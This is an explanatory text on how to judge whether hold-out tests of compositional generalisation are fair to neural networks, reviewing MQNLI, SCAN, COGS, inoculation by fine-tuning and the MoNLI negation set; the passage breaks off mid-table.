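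All the sentences follow one template. A quantifier ("every", "not every", "some" or "no") introduces the subject, and another introduces the object. The verb may have an adverb and a "not", and each noun may have an adjective. With 100 words for each noun, verb, adjective and adverb position, the template produces about 33 trillion sentences and more than 10²⁶ pairs that meet the dataset's rules. Geiger and colleagues made the vocabulary trivial to keep the task about logic. For example, two different nouns in the same position are always unrelated in meaning, so the task doesn't require knowing that a crow is a bird.

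The composition tree for this task combines both sentences, starting with the relations between corresponding words and working up to those between larger phrases. There are seven possible relations, including equivalence, entailment and reverse entailment. Each pair of quantifiers acts as a function that turns the relation between two smaller phrases into a relation between larger ones. All dogs are animals, so "every animal" followed by a verb entails "some dog" followed by the same verb. Swapping the quantifiers gives "some animal" and "every dog", and the entailment then runs from the second phrase to the first. A fair training set has to include examples of each such pair of function words applied to every relation it can receive as input.

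A program generates the training set, and a setting controls how much evidence the set contains, from the minimum that fairness requires to every possible pair. Like the eight-sentence example, the program makes the task hard by restricting how an intermediate value can arise, depending on the values next to it in the tree.

For the main experiment, Geiger and colleagues used the hardest setting. They drew 500,000 training pairs from those the program allowed and 10,000 test pairs from the rest. They then ran the memorising baseline on the training data and confirmed that it learned a perfect solution. They also balanced the three labels, because 98% of pairs would otherwise have been neutral. Random guessing is therefore right about a third of the time.

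They trained six neural models on this data. Each model had to predict the label for the whole pair and the relation within each of eleven smaller pairs of words and phrases, which supplied the intermediate values that the baseline had used. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

| Model | How it processes the two sentences | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBoW | Averages the words of each sentence and ignores their order | 88.0% | 54.0% |
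| TreeNN | Builds up each sentence separately, phrase by phrase | 67.0% | 53.7% |
| LSTM encoder | Reads each sentence separately, word by word | 98.4% | 52.5% |
| Attention LSTM | Reads word by word and compares words across the sentences | 73.7% | 47.3% |
| CompTreeNN | Combines both sentences along the composition tree | 99.7% | 80.2% |
| CompTreeNTN | Does the same with a more elaborate combining function | 99.9% | 90.3% |

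The four standard models' scores are even worse than they look, because a program that only counted negative words would beat them all by a wide margin. Geiger and colleagues point out that the number of these words ("no", "not" and "not every") across both sentences is always even when the first entails the second and always odd when they contradict each other. A program that answered "entailment" for even counts and "contradiction" for odd ones would therefore get every entailment and every contradiction right. On a test with equal numbers of each label, it would score about 67%.

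The clearest case is the LSTM encoder, which learned its training data almost perfectly and then got nearly half of the test pairs wrong. The memorising baseline had shown that the training data was sufficient, so a shortage of data can't explain this result on its own. Doubling the size of the models' internal vectors made almost no difference. Geiger and colleagues blame the models' design. Three of the four standard models compress each sentence into a single vector before comparing the two, but the task requires comparing them phrase by phrase. The fourth, the attention LSTM, can compare individual words but can't repeat the comparison for larger and larger phrases.

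When Geiger and colleagues withheld the intermediate values, all six models failed on the hardest setting. The task was then unfair by the paper's own standard, because the baseline can't fill its tables without those values. This second failure is therefore much weaker evidence about the models than the first. Of the four standard models, only CBoW did significantly better on the hardest setting with the intermediate values than without them, so their absence can't have been the main obstacle for the other three.

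### Later results on the same data

The scores from 2019 describe the models of that time. In 2021, Potts, together with Geiger and two other researchers, tried the hardest setting again with BERT, a transformer that had already learned from a large amount of ordinary English. They trained BERT further on the MQNLI data, including the labels for smaller phrases. It scored 88.5% on the test, close to the best tree model of 2019, although nobody had built the composition tree into it. A new LSTM model scored 46.3%. (They describe the tree models as the only ones to have passed 50% in 2019, but three of the standard models had scored between 52% and 54%.)

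The new LSTM read both sentences as one string, so it didn't have to compress each into a separate vector, and it still failed. Removing that bottleneck was evidently not enough, which casts some doubt on the earlier explanation. BERT's success is hard to attribute to a single cause. Its design differs from an LSTM's, but it also had evidence from outside the training set, because it had processed words such as "every" and "not" many times before the experiment. The 2019 models had to learn the equivalents of these words from scratch, because the dataset then used artificial symbols instead of English words.

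When Potts and the other researchers left out the labels for smaller phrases, BERT's score fell to 54.5%, so pretraining on English hadn't made up for the missing labels. With the labels, BERT seems to have learned part of the intended method. The researchers ran it on two examples, copied part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed as the composition tree predicted. For most of the phrases in the tree, they found sizeable groups of examples where the answer changed as predicted. The groups for the LSTM were much smaller.

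*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) turned this check into a training method and brought BERT to almost 100% accuracy. The researchers took the part of BERT's state that was supposed to represent the relation between the two verb phrases, such as "happily kicks every rock" and "kicks some large rock", and copied it from one example to another. They then trained BERT to give the answer that a correct program gives after the same change. They used only this one of the tree's intermediate values.

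That score doesn't show that BERT can solve the task from the original evidence. After an exchange, BERT learns to give the correct label for a new pair, which combines the subjects from one example with the verb phrases from the other. This can reveal answers for combinations that the hard setting deliberately kept out of training. The researchers also tried exchanging the phrases in the text itself and adding the new pairs to the training data. BERT then got everything right, which they call unsurprising because the extra pairs remove the need to generalise to unfamiliar combinations. Training on internal exchanges gives BERT much the same information.

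All these results come from models that are small and old by today's standards, so they do not show how a current language model would do.

### What the baseline takes for granted

Whether the test is fair depends on the tree. Suppose the tester describes the eight sentences with a flat tree, in which a single node receives the left letter, the operator and the right letter. That node needs a table with eight entries, and each training sentence fills only one. The four training sentences that passed the check under the two-level tree then give no information about the other four. The two-level tree made the test fair by assuming that the letter and operator on the right affect the answer only through the truth value they produce. Declaring a tree therefore amounts to declaring a hypothesis class, and it is open to the same challenge. Some tasks don't fit a tree at all, because one input affects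 the answer by two routes. Chang and colleagues found that transformers struggled with such a task even when the training data included the intermediate values, unless the data covered nearly every combination.

The method also needs the correct value at every node. A researcher who generates sentences with a program can have the program record these values, but most datasets contain only final answers. Film reviews, for example, may come with star ratings, but not with a record of how the meaning of each phrase contributed to the rating. The baseline can't learn from any amount of such data.

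A learner with narrower assumptions may need much less evidence than the baseline. Suppose it already assumes that "implies" is one of the four familiar formulas from the previous section, and that each operator either copies a truth value or reverses it. Two labelled sentences are then enough. "F implies εT" shows that ε copies and that "implies" gives true for F and T. "T implies not-T" shows that "not" reverses and that "implies" gives false for T and F. Of the four formulas, only "if p then q" fits both results. This learner would also get full marks after training on the altered set, which left three items undetermined for the baseline. The baseline's failure therefore shows only that a learner without these assumptions lacks the evidence. A tester could still fault a model for failing if it had good reason to know what "not" means.

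The baseline is also demanding because it keeps a separate table for every node. If "not" can occur in two places in a sentence, the baseline has to learn it twice. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they trained small transformers to apply a series of functions to a string of letters, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels. Even models that saw the result of every step in training did worse the more the positions and neighbours of each function in the test differed from those in training. If a function never appears first in training, the baseline can't apply it first, so a test that requires this would be unfair by its standard. Most people would expect a learner to assume that sorting works the same way wherever it comes in the series. A tester who shares that expectation needs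 a baseline with one table per function.

If a function appears only once for each possible input, that is enough for the baseline, which learns as much from one example as from a thousand. The transformers that Chang and colleagues and Pruthi and colleagues trained, however, were sensitive to how often something appeared in training. A fair training set can therefore be very difficult for a neural network to learn from.

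A dataset can also be easier than it looks. Two different series of functions sometimes amount to the same function overall, so a test series that is new to the model may still compute a function it saw in training. Pruthi and colleagues found that models trained only on final outputs seemed to generalise well when the test contained many such series, but scores dropped almost to zero when the overlap was removed. They conclude that these models can't generalise to series that produce a new overall function. That conclusion goes too far by the standard of the memorising baseline, because the training data left out the intermediate results.

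Another objection to the 2019 experiment is that the baseline was given the composition tree, while the standard models had to infer it using only the labels for smaller phrases. A critic could say that the success of a program given more information doesn't show that the test is fair to an LSTM. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that an LSTM could not learn the task from any data, but it has less force against the narrower claim that LSTMs don't learn the structure of the task by themselves from this evidence.

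The objection does not apply to the two tree models, which had the tree built in and received the same labels and training pairs as the others. CompTreeNTN still got about one test pair in ten wrong, and CompTreeNN about one in five. Neither missing evidence nor lack of access to the tree can explain these errors. Both models scored perfectly in easier settings, where the training set repeated the necessary information many times. So they could represent the solution, but did not reliably learn it from the minimum evidence that the baseline needed.

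## Auditing hold-out tests that already exist

When a published test comes without a list of rival rules or a baseline learner, readers have to work out what a failure on it means. This matters most for hold-out tests, in which researchers deliberately keep certain combinations out of the training data and then test the model on them. An audit has to establish what the researchers withheld and whether any rival rule fits the data they left in. It should also check whether the marking requires anything beyond the ability being tested. If the model also learned from other data, the withheld cases may have appeared there.

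### Missing steps in tests of logic

Bowman (2013), in *Can recursive neural tensor networks learn logical reasoning?*, trained a small neural network to label the logical relation between two short sentences, with seven labels to choose from. The data consisted of about 12,000 sentence pairs in some 200 sets, and each set used a single pattern of reasoning. One set pairs "most dogs bark" with "no dogs bark", "most cats bark" with "no cats bark", and so on. The sentences in each of these pairs can't both be true but can both be false, so the correct label is "alternation".

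When Bowman withheld a random 15% of every set, the network labelled all the withheld sentence pairs correctly. He then withheld whole patterns, in three increasingly strict settings. For "most" and "no", SET-OUT removes only the pairs about barking, so the pair "most dogs are European" and "no dogs are European" stays in training. SUBCLASS-OUT removes every pair whose sentences differ only in that one has "most" and the other has "no". PAIR-OUT removes all pairs with "most" in one sentence and "no" in the other, including those whose nouns or verbs also differ. Bowman did the same for two other pairs of quantifiers. The table shows the network's accuracy on the barking sentences.

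| Quantifiers | SET-OUT | SUBCLASS-OUT | PAIR-OUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "most" and "no" | 100% | 100% | 93.6% |
| "two" and "all" | 0% | 100% | 94.7% |
| "some" and "no" | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Geiger and colleagues judge SUBCLASS-OUT and PAIR-OUT unfair. In "most dogs bark" and "no dogs bark", the phrases after the quantifiers are identical, so the composition tree's function for "most" and "no" receives "equivalence" as input. SUBCLASS-OUT withholds every example in which the function receives that input, which leaves one entry empty in the memorising baseline's table for the function. PAIR-OUT withholds every example of the function, so the whole table is empty.

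Yet the network did very well on "most" and "no" in both settings. Bowman points out that the answer follows from other examples. "Most dogs bark" entails "some dogs bark", which is the negation of "no dogs bark", so "most dogs bark" and "no dogs bark" can't both be true. A learner that can chain relations like this doesn't need the withheld examples, so the test is fair to it. The test is unfair to the baseline because the baseline can't chain relations.

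The relation between "some" and "no" is harder to derive because it is negation, meaning that exactly one of the two sentences must be true. Bowman argues that without examples of this pair, the remaining data support only alternation, the weaker conclusion that the two can't both be true. He notes that the network gave this answer every time in SUBCLASS-OUT and 84% of the time in PAIR-OUT. But his derivation, which relies on "most" entailing "some" and excluding "no", doesn't work. By the same reasoning, since being a dog entails being an animal and excludes being a cat, no animal could be a cat. His premises leave the relation between "some" and "no" open, so they support the network's answer no better than the correct one.

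In the SET-OUT setting, the training data still paired "some" with "no" in sentences about being European or mobile, so the function had received the input it needed, but the network answered "alternation" every time. Missing evidence can't explain that failure, so it may not fully explain the same mistake in the stricter settings. It also can't explain why the score for "two" and "all" rose from 0% to 100% when Bowman removed more examples.

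Veldhoen and Zuidema used Bowman's data for a different test in *Can neural networks learn logical reasoning?* (*Proceedings of the Conference on Logic and Machine Learning in Natural Language*, 2017). They withheld the pairs that are equivalent under De Morgan's laws, such as "all dogs bark" with "no dogs don't bark", and "not all dogs bark" with "some dogs don't bark". In both examples the nouns are equivalent and the verb phrases are negations of each other. According to Geiger and colleagues, only the withheld pairs give this combination of inputs to the function for "all" and "no" or to the function for "not all" and "some". The baseline's tables for both functions therefore have gaps.

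Chaining helps less here. A learner could derive either law from the other, because "not all" is the opposite of "all" and "no" is the opposite of "some", but Veldhoen and Zuidema withheld both. As Geiger and colleagues note, the system of logic that Bowman used for "most" and "no" can't derive either law. In that system, "some dog eats" and "every dog does not eat" would be unrelated, although they contradict each other. A failure on this test is therefore weaker evidence against a model than a failure on "most" and "no" would have been.

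### Does "jump" license "jump twice"?

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands paired with the actions that carry them out. "Jump left" means turning left and then jumping, and "jump thrice" means jumping three times. They trained recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and then produce the actions one at a time. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Another network reached about 93% accuracy after training on only 4% of the commands.

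Lake and Baroni then trained the networks on all commands that take up to 22 actions and tested them on those that take 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right. Lake and Baroni call this test "a fair task for a system that is correctly translating the input commands". But such a system has already found the intended rule, and an auditor has to check whether the training examples lead to that rule. One rival rule that fits the training data perfectly is to translate correctly but never produce more than 22 actions. In a follow-up that shows how much a rule like this matters, Lake and Baroni told the network how many actions to produce, and its score rose to 60.2%. The wrong length therefore accounts for much of its failure, but not all of it.

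In the best-known SCAN test, the word "jump" appears in training only as a complete command. The other verbs appear alone and in every kind of combination, such as "walk twice" and "run left". The network must then carry out commands such as "jump twice". Lake and Baroni report that their networks failed "spectacularly" at this.

The case for the test is that "twice" does the same thing to every verb it has appeared with. *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019) argues that a system that has extracted the rule that "X twice" means doing X and then X again should have no trouble with a new verb. The rival rules are also odd. Someone who answers "jump twice" with a single jump must believe that "twice" repeats walking, running and looking but not jumping, a rule that resembles Goodman's "grue".

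The case against the test's fairness is that no training example applies "twice" to jumping. The memorising baseline would fail because its table for "twice" has no entry for a jump, so the test does not meet the formal condition for fairness. The rule for "X twice" covers jumping only if the learner already treats "jump" as a possible X, and the training data give it some reason not to. Another SCAN verb, "turn", has restricted uses, since it never appears without a direction. *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* (Kim, Linzen and Smolensky, 2022) also reports that bare "jump" makes up 10% of the training set. Over 100,000 training trials, Lake and Baroni's networks therefore saw "jump" about 10,000 times, never next to another word. If the learner treats these as random samples of the language, the size principle strongly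 favours the rule that "jump" always stands alone.

That rule is a weak rival, though, because if "jump" can't combine with other words, then "jump twice" has no meaning and the rule gives no alternative answer. A learner that must answer anyway has little to go on except how "twice" works with other verbs. The test is therefore fair if we consider only rules that treat verbs as a category, but it is unfair to a learner that has to discover that category from these examples. A failure shows only that the network lacked a preference for such rules. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022) found that similar networks succeeded almost perfectly after simple changes to the training data.

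Lake and Baroni compare their network to a person who learns a new verb, "to dax", and immediately understands "dax twice". Unlike the network, the person in this thought experiment already knows English and has not heard "dax" on its own thousands of times. Psychologists have run comparable experiments with invented words. In Jean Berko's "wug" test of 1958, the experimenter shows a child a picture of a "wug", then a picture of two, and waits for the plural. A child who answers "wugs" can't be recalling the word and must have extended a pattern from other nouns, but that child has also had years of practice with English plurals.

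Experiments on simpler rules have given mixed results. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, review studies of whether learners can extend "same" and "different" to new objects. Infants succeeded in some of these studies, while preschool children struggled in a seemingly similar task. People's success depends heavily on the set-up, so a tester who uses it as a standard needs to give people the same evidence as the model.

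*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that Lake, Baroni and a co-author later criticised their own original findings and proposed new tests. In one, networks must interpret "jump around right" after training in which "jump", "around" and "right" are all familiar. The training therefore no longer supports the rival rule that "jump" is only used alone. Performance improved considerably, but the researchers still concluded that the networks had not learned to compose meanings. The isolation of "jump" seems to explain only part of the original failure.

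### When the answer format is part of the test

Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen designed *COGS* (2020) to test whether models can work out the meanings of new sentences. The model must translate each English sentence into a logical form, a formula that spells out who did what. For "A dog saw Emma", the formula is

dog(x_1) AND see.agent(x_2, x_1) AND see.theme(x_2, Emma).

Thing 1 is a dog, event 2 is an act of seeing, the dog does the seeing, and Emma is what it sees. The number after each x is the corresponding word's position in the sentence, counting from zero. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected formula character for character.

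In the training data, phrases such as "on the table" describe only the object of a sentence, as in "Emma ate the cake on the table". One part of the test uses them to describe the subject, as in "The cake on the table burned". This part looked impossible, since all nine earlier results listed in *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) were 0%.

Wu and colleagues give two reasons not to blame the models straight away. One is that a learner that has only seen these phrases with objects could reasonably conclude that they occur only with objects, because languages often treat subjects and objects differently. They therefore call this part of the test arguably unfair in Geiger's sense.

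The other reason is the format, which numbers variables by word position. A subject comes early in the sentence, so a phrase attached to it gets low numbers, but in training such phrases appear only with higher ones. Replacing every x_3 in a formula with x_46 doesn't change its meaning, but makes the answer wrong under COGS's marking.

To separate the two problems, Wu and colleagues changed the training data in several ways and retrained an LSTM and a transformer from scratch. They moved some objects to the front of the sentence, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lent", and inserted "um" at random to shift the words' position numbers. Separately, they added phrases such as "painting the spaceship" to both subjects and objects. Each score is an average over 20 runs.

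| Training data | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Some objects moved to the front | 8.1% | 18.6% |
| The same, with "um" inserted | 8.7% | 20.5% |
| "Painting" phrases added to subjects and objects | 54.9% | 24.7% |
| The same, with the label used for "on the table" phrases | 88.7% | 82.7% |

The table only partly supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the numbering is mostly to blame. Moving objects and adding "um" changes the numbers without showing the model a subject with a descriptive phrase, and these changes brought the scores only to about 9% and 21%. The large gains came from sentences such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze". These vary the numbers too, but they also show that subjects can have descriptive phrases, which the original data left open. In the last row, the formulas even use the same label as the test. The missing evidence may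 well have mattered more than the numbering.

The format clearly mattered elsewhere. Removing the redundant "x" and underscore from each variable raised the transformer's score from 62.4% to 81.1% on sentences whose object is a name that appears only by itself in training. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to write "x" after a comma, because "x" follows a comma 44,846 times in the training formulas, while the most common name, Emma, does so only 4,279 times. The effect was less consistent for the LSTM, which did worse on the same sentences when they removed those two symbols but better when they also removed the brackets.

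COGS also tests sentences with three to twelve layers of nesting, such as "Noah knew that Emma said that John saw that the cat painted", while its training sentences have at most two. Deeper sentences are longer, so their formulas need numbers that the models have never seen. Wu and colleagues removed this obstacle by joining existing training examples into longer ones, without adding deeper nesting. Both models then far outperformed the best published results, so the earlier failures had little to do with depth.

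The revised benchmark, ReCOGS, drops the redundant symbols, replaces the position numbers with random ones and accepts any consistent renumbering. The models now get some answers right in every part, although the LSTM averages only 13.4% and the transformer 4.5% on descriptive phrases attached to subjects. Both models did much better when Wu and colleagues restored the original numbering in ReCOGS, so the old format had also been helping them. It let a model copy the order of the words instead of tracking who was who.

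Changing the format can also change what the test measures. An earlier revision by other researchers removed the variables, and scores rose sharply. But Wu and colleagues show that the revised formula for "A zebra needs to walk" means that a zebra needs a zebra to walk, and the two zebras could be different animals. Scores rose partly because the model no longer had to represent such sentences correctly. A reviewer of the ReCOGS paper worried that researchers might keep reformatting the data until scores improved. Wu and colleagues reply that such changes can be useful as long as the new formulas are true in the same situations as the old ones.

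### New words that the model already knew

Most of COGS tests familiar sentence structures with words the model has had limited exposure to in training. For example, "hedgehog" appears in only one training sentence, as a subject, and the test uses it as an object. One example is very little for a neural network to learn from, and *COGS* reports that raising the number from one to 100 significantly improved generalisation to new uses of such words in all three models tested.

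A pretrained model's pretraining data almost certainly includes sentences in which someone sees or catches a hedgehog, so the combination is new only relative to the COGS training set. This makes the test fairer in one respect, because the model has evidence that "hedgehog" can be an object, but a correct answer no longer shows that the model has generalised.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect with T5, a language model pretrained on about a trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English web text. With the original words, T5 got 83% of the COGS generalisation set right. They then replaced "hedgehog" and similar words with strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that these did not occur in T5's pretraining text, and the score fell to between 64% and 69%. In another version, they replaced each held-out word with a new entry in T5's vocabulary, whose vector (the list of numbers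 that represents a word inside the model) pretraining had never adjusted. The score was then 32% or 6%, depending on how they chose the vector's starting values.

A drop in accuracy could also mean that T5 has trouble with strange words in general. Kim and colleagues therefore added a control in which the replaced word keeps the role it had in training, as in "The bahufowu ate the donut". The table compares accuracy on this control with accuracy on new uses of the same words. It leaves out the tests of new sentence structures.

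| Form of the held-out word | Familiar role | New use |
|---|---|---|
| Original English word | 97.3% | 96.3% |
| Made-up string | 69.9–78.3% | 74.0–79.8% |
| New vector, random values | 79.3% | 36.8% |
| New vector, average of existing vectors | 37.9% | 7.0% |
| New vector, taken from unused entries | 40.4% | 6.8% |

With made-up strings, T5 did no worse on new uses than in familiar roles. The drop from 96% therefore seems to come from the difficulty of handling an unfamiliar string, and is not good evidence that leaked sentences had hidden an inability to combine words. With new vectors set to random values, however, T5 handled the word fairly well in its old role but failed on most new uses. Difficulty with the word itself can't explain that gap.

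However, the version with new vectors may place an extra demand on pretrained models. A smaller T5 with no pretraining scored 75% with random new vectors, while the same design with full pretraining scored 28%. The fully pretrained model had adapted to the vectors of its existing vocabulary, and its input would rarely include an untrained one in ordinary use. Made-up strings are closer to the form in which such a model normally receives new words, and Kim and colleagues compare them to the invented words used in experiments with people. They recommend choosing the method that suits the question. Someone who wants to know whether a model applies rules regardless of how words are represented should use both.

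*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) repeated the comparison and again found that replacing the words sharply lowered the scores of pretrained models but not those of models without pretraining, for which "hedgehog" is as arbitrary as any other string.

Leaked words don't explain all of the benefit of pretraining. In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) found that pretraining only on languages other than English, or only on computer code, also significantly improved results on SCAN and COGS. These models had little chance to see English words such as "hedgehog" in use during pretraining. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly worsened results, so the benefit seems to depend on some similarity between the pretraining data and the task.

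Kim and colleagues could search T5's pretraining text because it is public. If a developer keeps a model's training data private, testers can't confirm that a made-up string is new to the model, let alone that a combination of ordinary words is.

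## After a failure: changing the training data to find the cause

An audit can show that the training data left the intended rule open, but not that this caused a particular model's failure, because the model might have failed even with complete evidence. To find the cause, a tester has to change the training data and see whether the failure goes away.

### A small dose of the test

A challenge set is a test set that targets a suspected weakness of models trained on a standard dataset. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) ask what to conclude when a model does well on the standard test and badly on the challenge set. The failure may come from a dataset weakness, a gap in the training data that suitable further examples can repair. It may also come from a model weakness, which persists even after the model has trained on such examples. Both can contribute to the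 same failure.

The method for telling them apart works like a vaccination, with a few challenge examples as the dose. (Inoculation prompting, a method from safety research, is a different technique.)

1. Train the model on the standard dataset.
2. Test it on both the standard test set and the challenge set, and note the gap between the two scores.
3. Fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training, on a small number of challenge examples that are not in the challenge test.
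4. Test it again on both sets.

If the gap closes and the standard score doesn't fall, Liu and colleagues conclude that the standard dataset lacked variety and that the challenge set revealed no weakness in this type of model. If neither score changes, they attribute the failure to the model. If the standard score falls, the result is harder to interpret, whatever happens on the challenge set. The two datasets then conflict in some way, perhaps because one answer is much more common in one of them, or because one contains a pattern that predicts the answers.

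Liu and colleagues tried this on five challenge sets for natural language inference, which other researchers had built by altering sentence pairs from a standard dataset called MultiNLI. The table shows the results for ESIM, a network based on LSTMs.

| Challenge set | How it alters a sentence pair | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the second sentence | 100 examples close over 90% of the gap |
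| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence | 100 examples close over 90% of the gap |
| Spelling errors | Misspells a word, as in "disobeyed your ordets" | Little change |
| Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" five times to the first sentence | Little change |
| Numerical reasoning | Introduces amounts such as "less than 750 pounds" | 100 examples close the whole gap, but the standard score falls substantially |

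A hundred examples amount to less than 0.03% of the MultiNLI training data. A second network gave the same pattern, though it needed 750 examples to close the numerical gap. The length mismatch result is weak evidence, because ESIM's score on that set started only 2.5% below its standard score. The spelling result is more informative. A version of ESIM that could also read words letter by letter did not improve much either, so the problem seems to go beyond how the network represents words.

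These networks are now of historical interest, and we can't infer from their scores how current models would do. But the reasoning behind the method doesn't depend on the type of model.

### What a quick repair may have taught

A network is unlikely to have learned to reason about quantities from a hundred examples, and Liu and colleagues didn't think it had. They found that three rules are enough to do well on the numerical set.

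1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction".
2. If the second sentence contains either phrase, answer "neutral".
3. Otherwise, answer "entailment".

These rules don't use the numbers in the sentences, but they label 6,233 of the 7,596 pairs correctly, or 82%. Guessing would get a third right, since the three labels are equally common. The results are consistent with a network that learned something like these rules, which would close the gap on the challenge set but do worse on ordinary sentences, where "more than" doesn't indicate a neutral label.

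The two clean repairs are open to a similar doubt. Every pair in the negation set ends with "and false is not true", so a network can recover its score by learning to ignore that phrase. The recovery supports the verdict of a dataset weakness, because the network evidently could handle the phrase once it had been trained on it, but it does not show that the network now understands negation.

Liu and colleagues also ran the method on Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test that adds a misleading sentence to each passage. For a question about where Super Bowl 50 took place, the added sentence might be "Champ Bowl 40 took place in Chicago". Fine-tuning a network on 400 such examples closed more than 60% of the gap between its scores on the original and adversarial tests, but lowered its score on the original. The misleading sentence always came last, so the network had probably learned to ignore the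 end of the passage.

This suspicion is easy to test. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, made a second version of the challenge set with the sentences of each passage in random order. A model that ignores the last sentence can still be misled in this version, and it will sometimes miss the answer. If a repair also works on the shuffled passages, it can't depend on the position of the misleading sentence.

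### Varying the repair and the retest separately

Shuffling changes only one feature of the retest. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) had already turned this idea into a general procedure in *Diversify Your Datasets*. They used BERT trained on MultiNLI and generated many sentence pairs from templates, so that they could choose exactly how the fine-tuning examples differed from the test.

One of their topics was the pair of constructions in "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". Before fine-tuning, BERT labelled nearly everything an entailment and got only about 2% of the contradictions right. After fine-tuning on up to 4,000 examples, it got about 90% right. Fine-tuning also helped with verbs absent from the fine-tuning examples, but it helped less with long, complicated sentences if all the examples had been short and simple. The failure was therefore mainly due to a weakness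 in the training data, and the experiment also shows which examples a better dataset would need.

The other topic was numbers. If a farmer owns 12 goats, for instance, the farmer owns more than 9. BERT started at about 40% accuracy and needed around 10,000 examples before it seemed to succeed. Under the original method, this also counts as a dataset weakness. Rozen and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on other ranges, using the same sentence templates. On numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299, accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples and seemed to have stopped rising. They conclude that BERT had mostly memorised pairs of numbers, and that this is an inherent weakness of the model.

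The first half of that conclusion is plausible. There are only 400 ordered pairs of numbers between 30 and 49, so 20,000 examples could show each pair about fifty times. The second half is less secure, because the examples don't show that 79 is more than 60. A model with no earlier training could not learn this from them, and the memorising baseline would have no entry for it. BERT's earlier training text contained many numbers, which is a reason to expect more of BERT, but the fault may then lie in what it learned from that text.

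Rozen and colleagues' earlier result also suggests that BERT had learned something more general than a list of number pairs. After training on 100,000 examples that used numbers from 2 to 999, BERT was nearly perfect on templates it had not seen. That range contains almost a million ordered pairs, and the examples can have covered at most about a tenth of them, so memorised pairs would not explain the accuracy unless the sampling was very uneven. The safer conclusion is that training on a narrow range of numbers doesn't teach BERT to compare numbers outside that range.

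### When fine-tuning changes nothing

Liu and colleagues say that an unchanged score reveals a "fundamental weakness" of the model. That claim is too strong, because they never used more than 1,000 examples and BERT needed ten times as many to make progress on numbers. The score may also stay the same because the additional examples don't settle which generalisation is intended. A few hundred misspelled words, for example, can't determine how a network should read every other misspelling.

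In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (2021), Gupta, Bhat and colleagues report a failed attempt to repair a model. The model, based on RoBERTa (a relative of BERT), had to judge statements against a table of facts, such as the release date and length of an album. It ignored relevant rows, relied on the wording of the statement, and used facts learned in pretraining instead of the table's altered ones. Fine-tuning on altered examples did not fix these problems, and it lowered the model's overall performance. The result leaves open whether other examples would have worked.

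A second learner can help identify the cause, as the memorising baseline did with the artificial datasets. If any other model learns the task from the same examples, it is harder to blame the first model's failure on unclear training data.

### Repairing negation, and finding the next gap

The most instructive repair concerns the word "not". Flowers are plants, so "the children are holding flowers" entails "the children are holding plants". Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of entailment, because children who are not holding plants can't be holding flowers. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduced MoNLI, a challenge set built around this pattern. In 1,202 of its 2,678 sentence pairs, the word that changes is within the scope of "not". The sentences come from the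 training data of SNLI, another standard dataset, and the replacement words also occur there, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain a failure.

BERT, trained on SNLI, got 94.4% of the pairs without negation right but only 2.2% of the negated ones. Random guessing would have scored 50% on the negated pairs, so BERT must have been following a definite rule, and a program that ignored "not" would score zero.

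Geiger and colleagues searched SNLI and found only 38 examples with a negation in both sentences. They then added MultiNLI, which has about 18,000 such examples, and the results hardly changed. This doesn't settle whether the training data ruled out the model's generalisation, because the added examples might not involve swapping a word for a more general or more specific one, a pattern that is harder to search for than a negation.

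They therefore fine-tuned the models on some of the negated pairs. To prevent memorisation, they swapped none of the same words in the test as in the fine-tuning examples. They call this task "hard, but fair". The models' scores without negation showed that they could already identify how the test words were related, and the fine-tuning examples included cases where "not" reversed the same relation between other words.

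| Model | SNLI before | SNLI after | Negated pairs before | Negated pairs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBoW | 78.9% | 65.9% | 22.9% | 95.5% |
| BiLSTM | 81.6% | 74.6% | 37.9% | 93.5% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 56.9% | 39.4% | 96.2% |
| BERT | 90.8% | 90.5% | 2.2% | 90.0% |

All four models learned the negated pairs, so the fine-tuning examples were sufficient. Only BERT kept its score on SNLI, which makes it the one clear case of a dataset weakness by Liu and colleagues' criteria. Much of its success came from pretraining. When the researchers trained BERT on the negated pairs alone, without SNLI, it scored 96.7%, but a copy with no pretraining scored only 62.3%. BERT learned what "not" does from the fine-tuning examples, having already learned that flowers are plants during pretraining.

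The CBoW model ignores word order, so it can't determine which part of a sentence a "not" applies to. It still got 95.5% right, so the test evidently doesn't require this ability.

*ScoNe* (She, Potts and colleagues, 2023) closed that loophole by rewriting each of the 1,202 negated pairs in six ways, with up to two negations that may or may not affect the word that changes. In "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse", the "not" does not affect "horse". In "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse", two negations affect it and cancel out. The table gives the accuracy of DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, after training on three general datasets and then after additional training on MoNLI.

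| Negations | Effect on the entailment | General training | MoNLI added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 82.0% | 96.2% |
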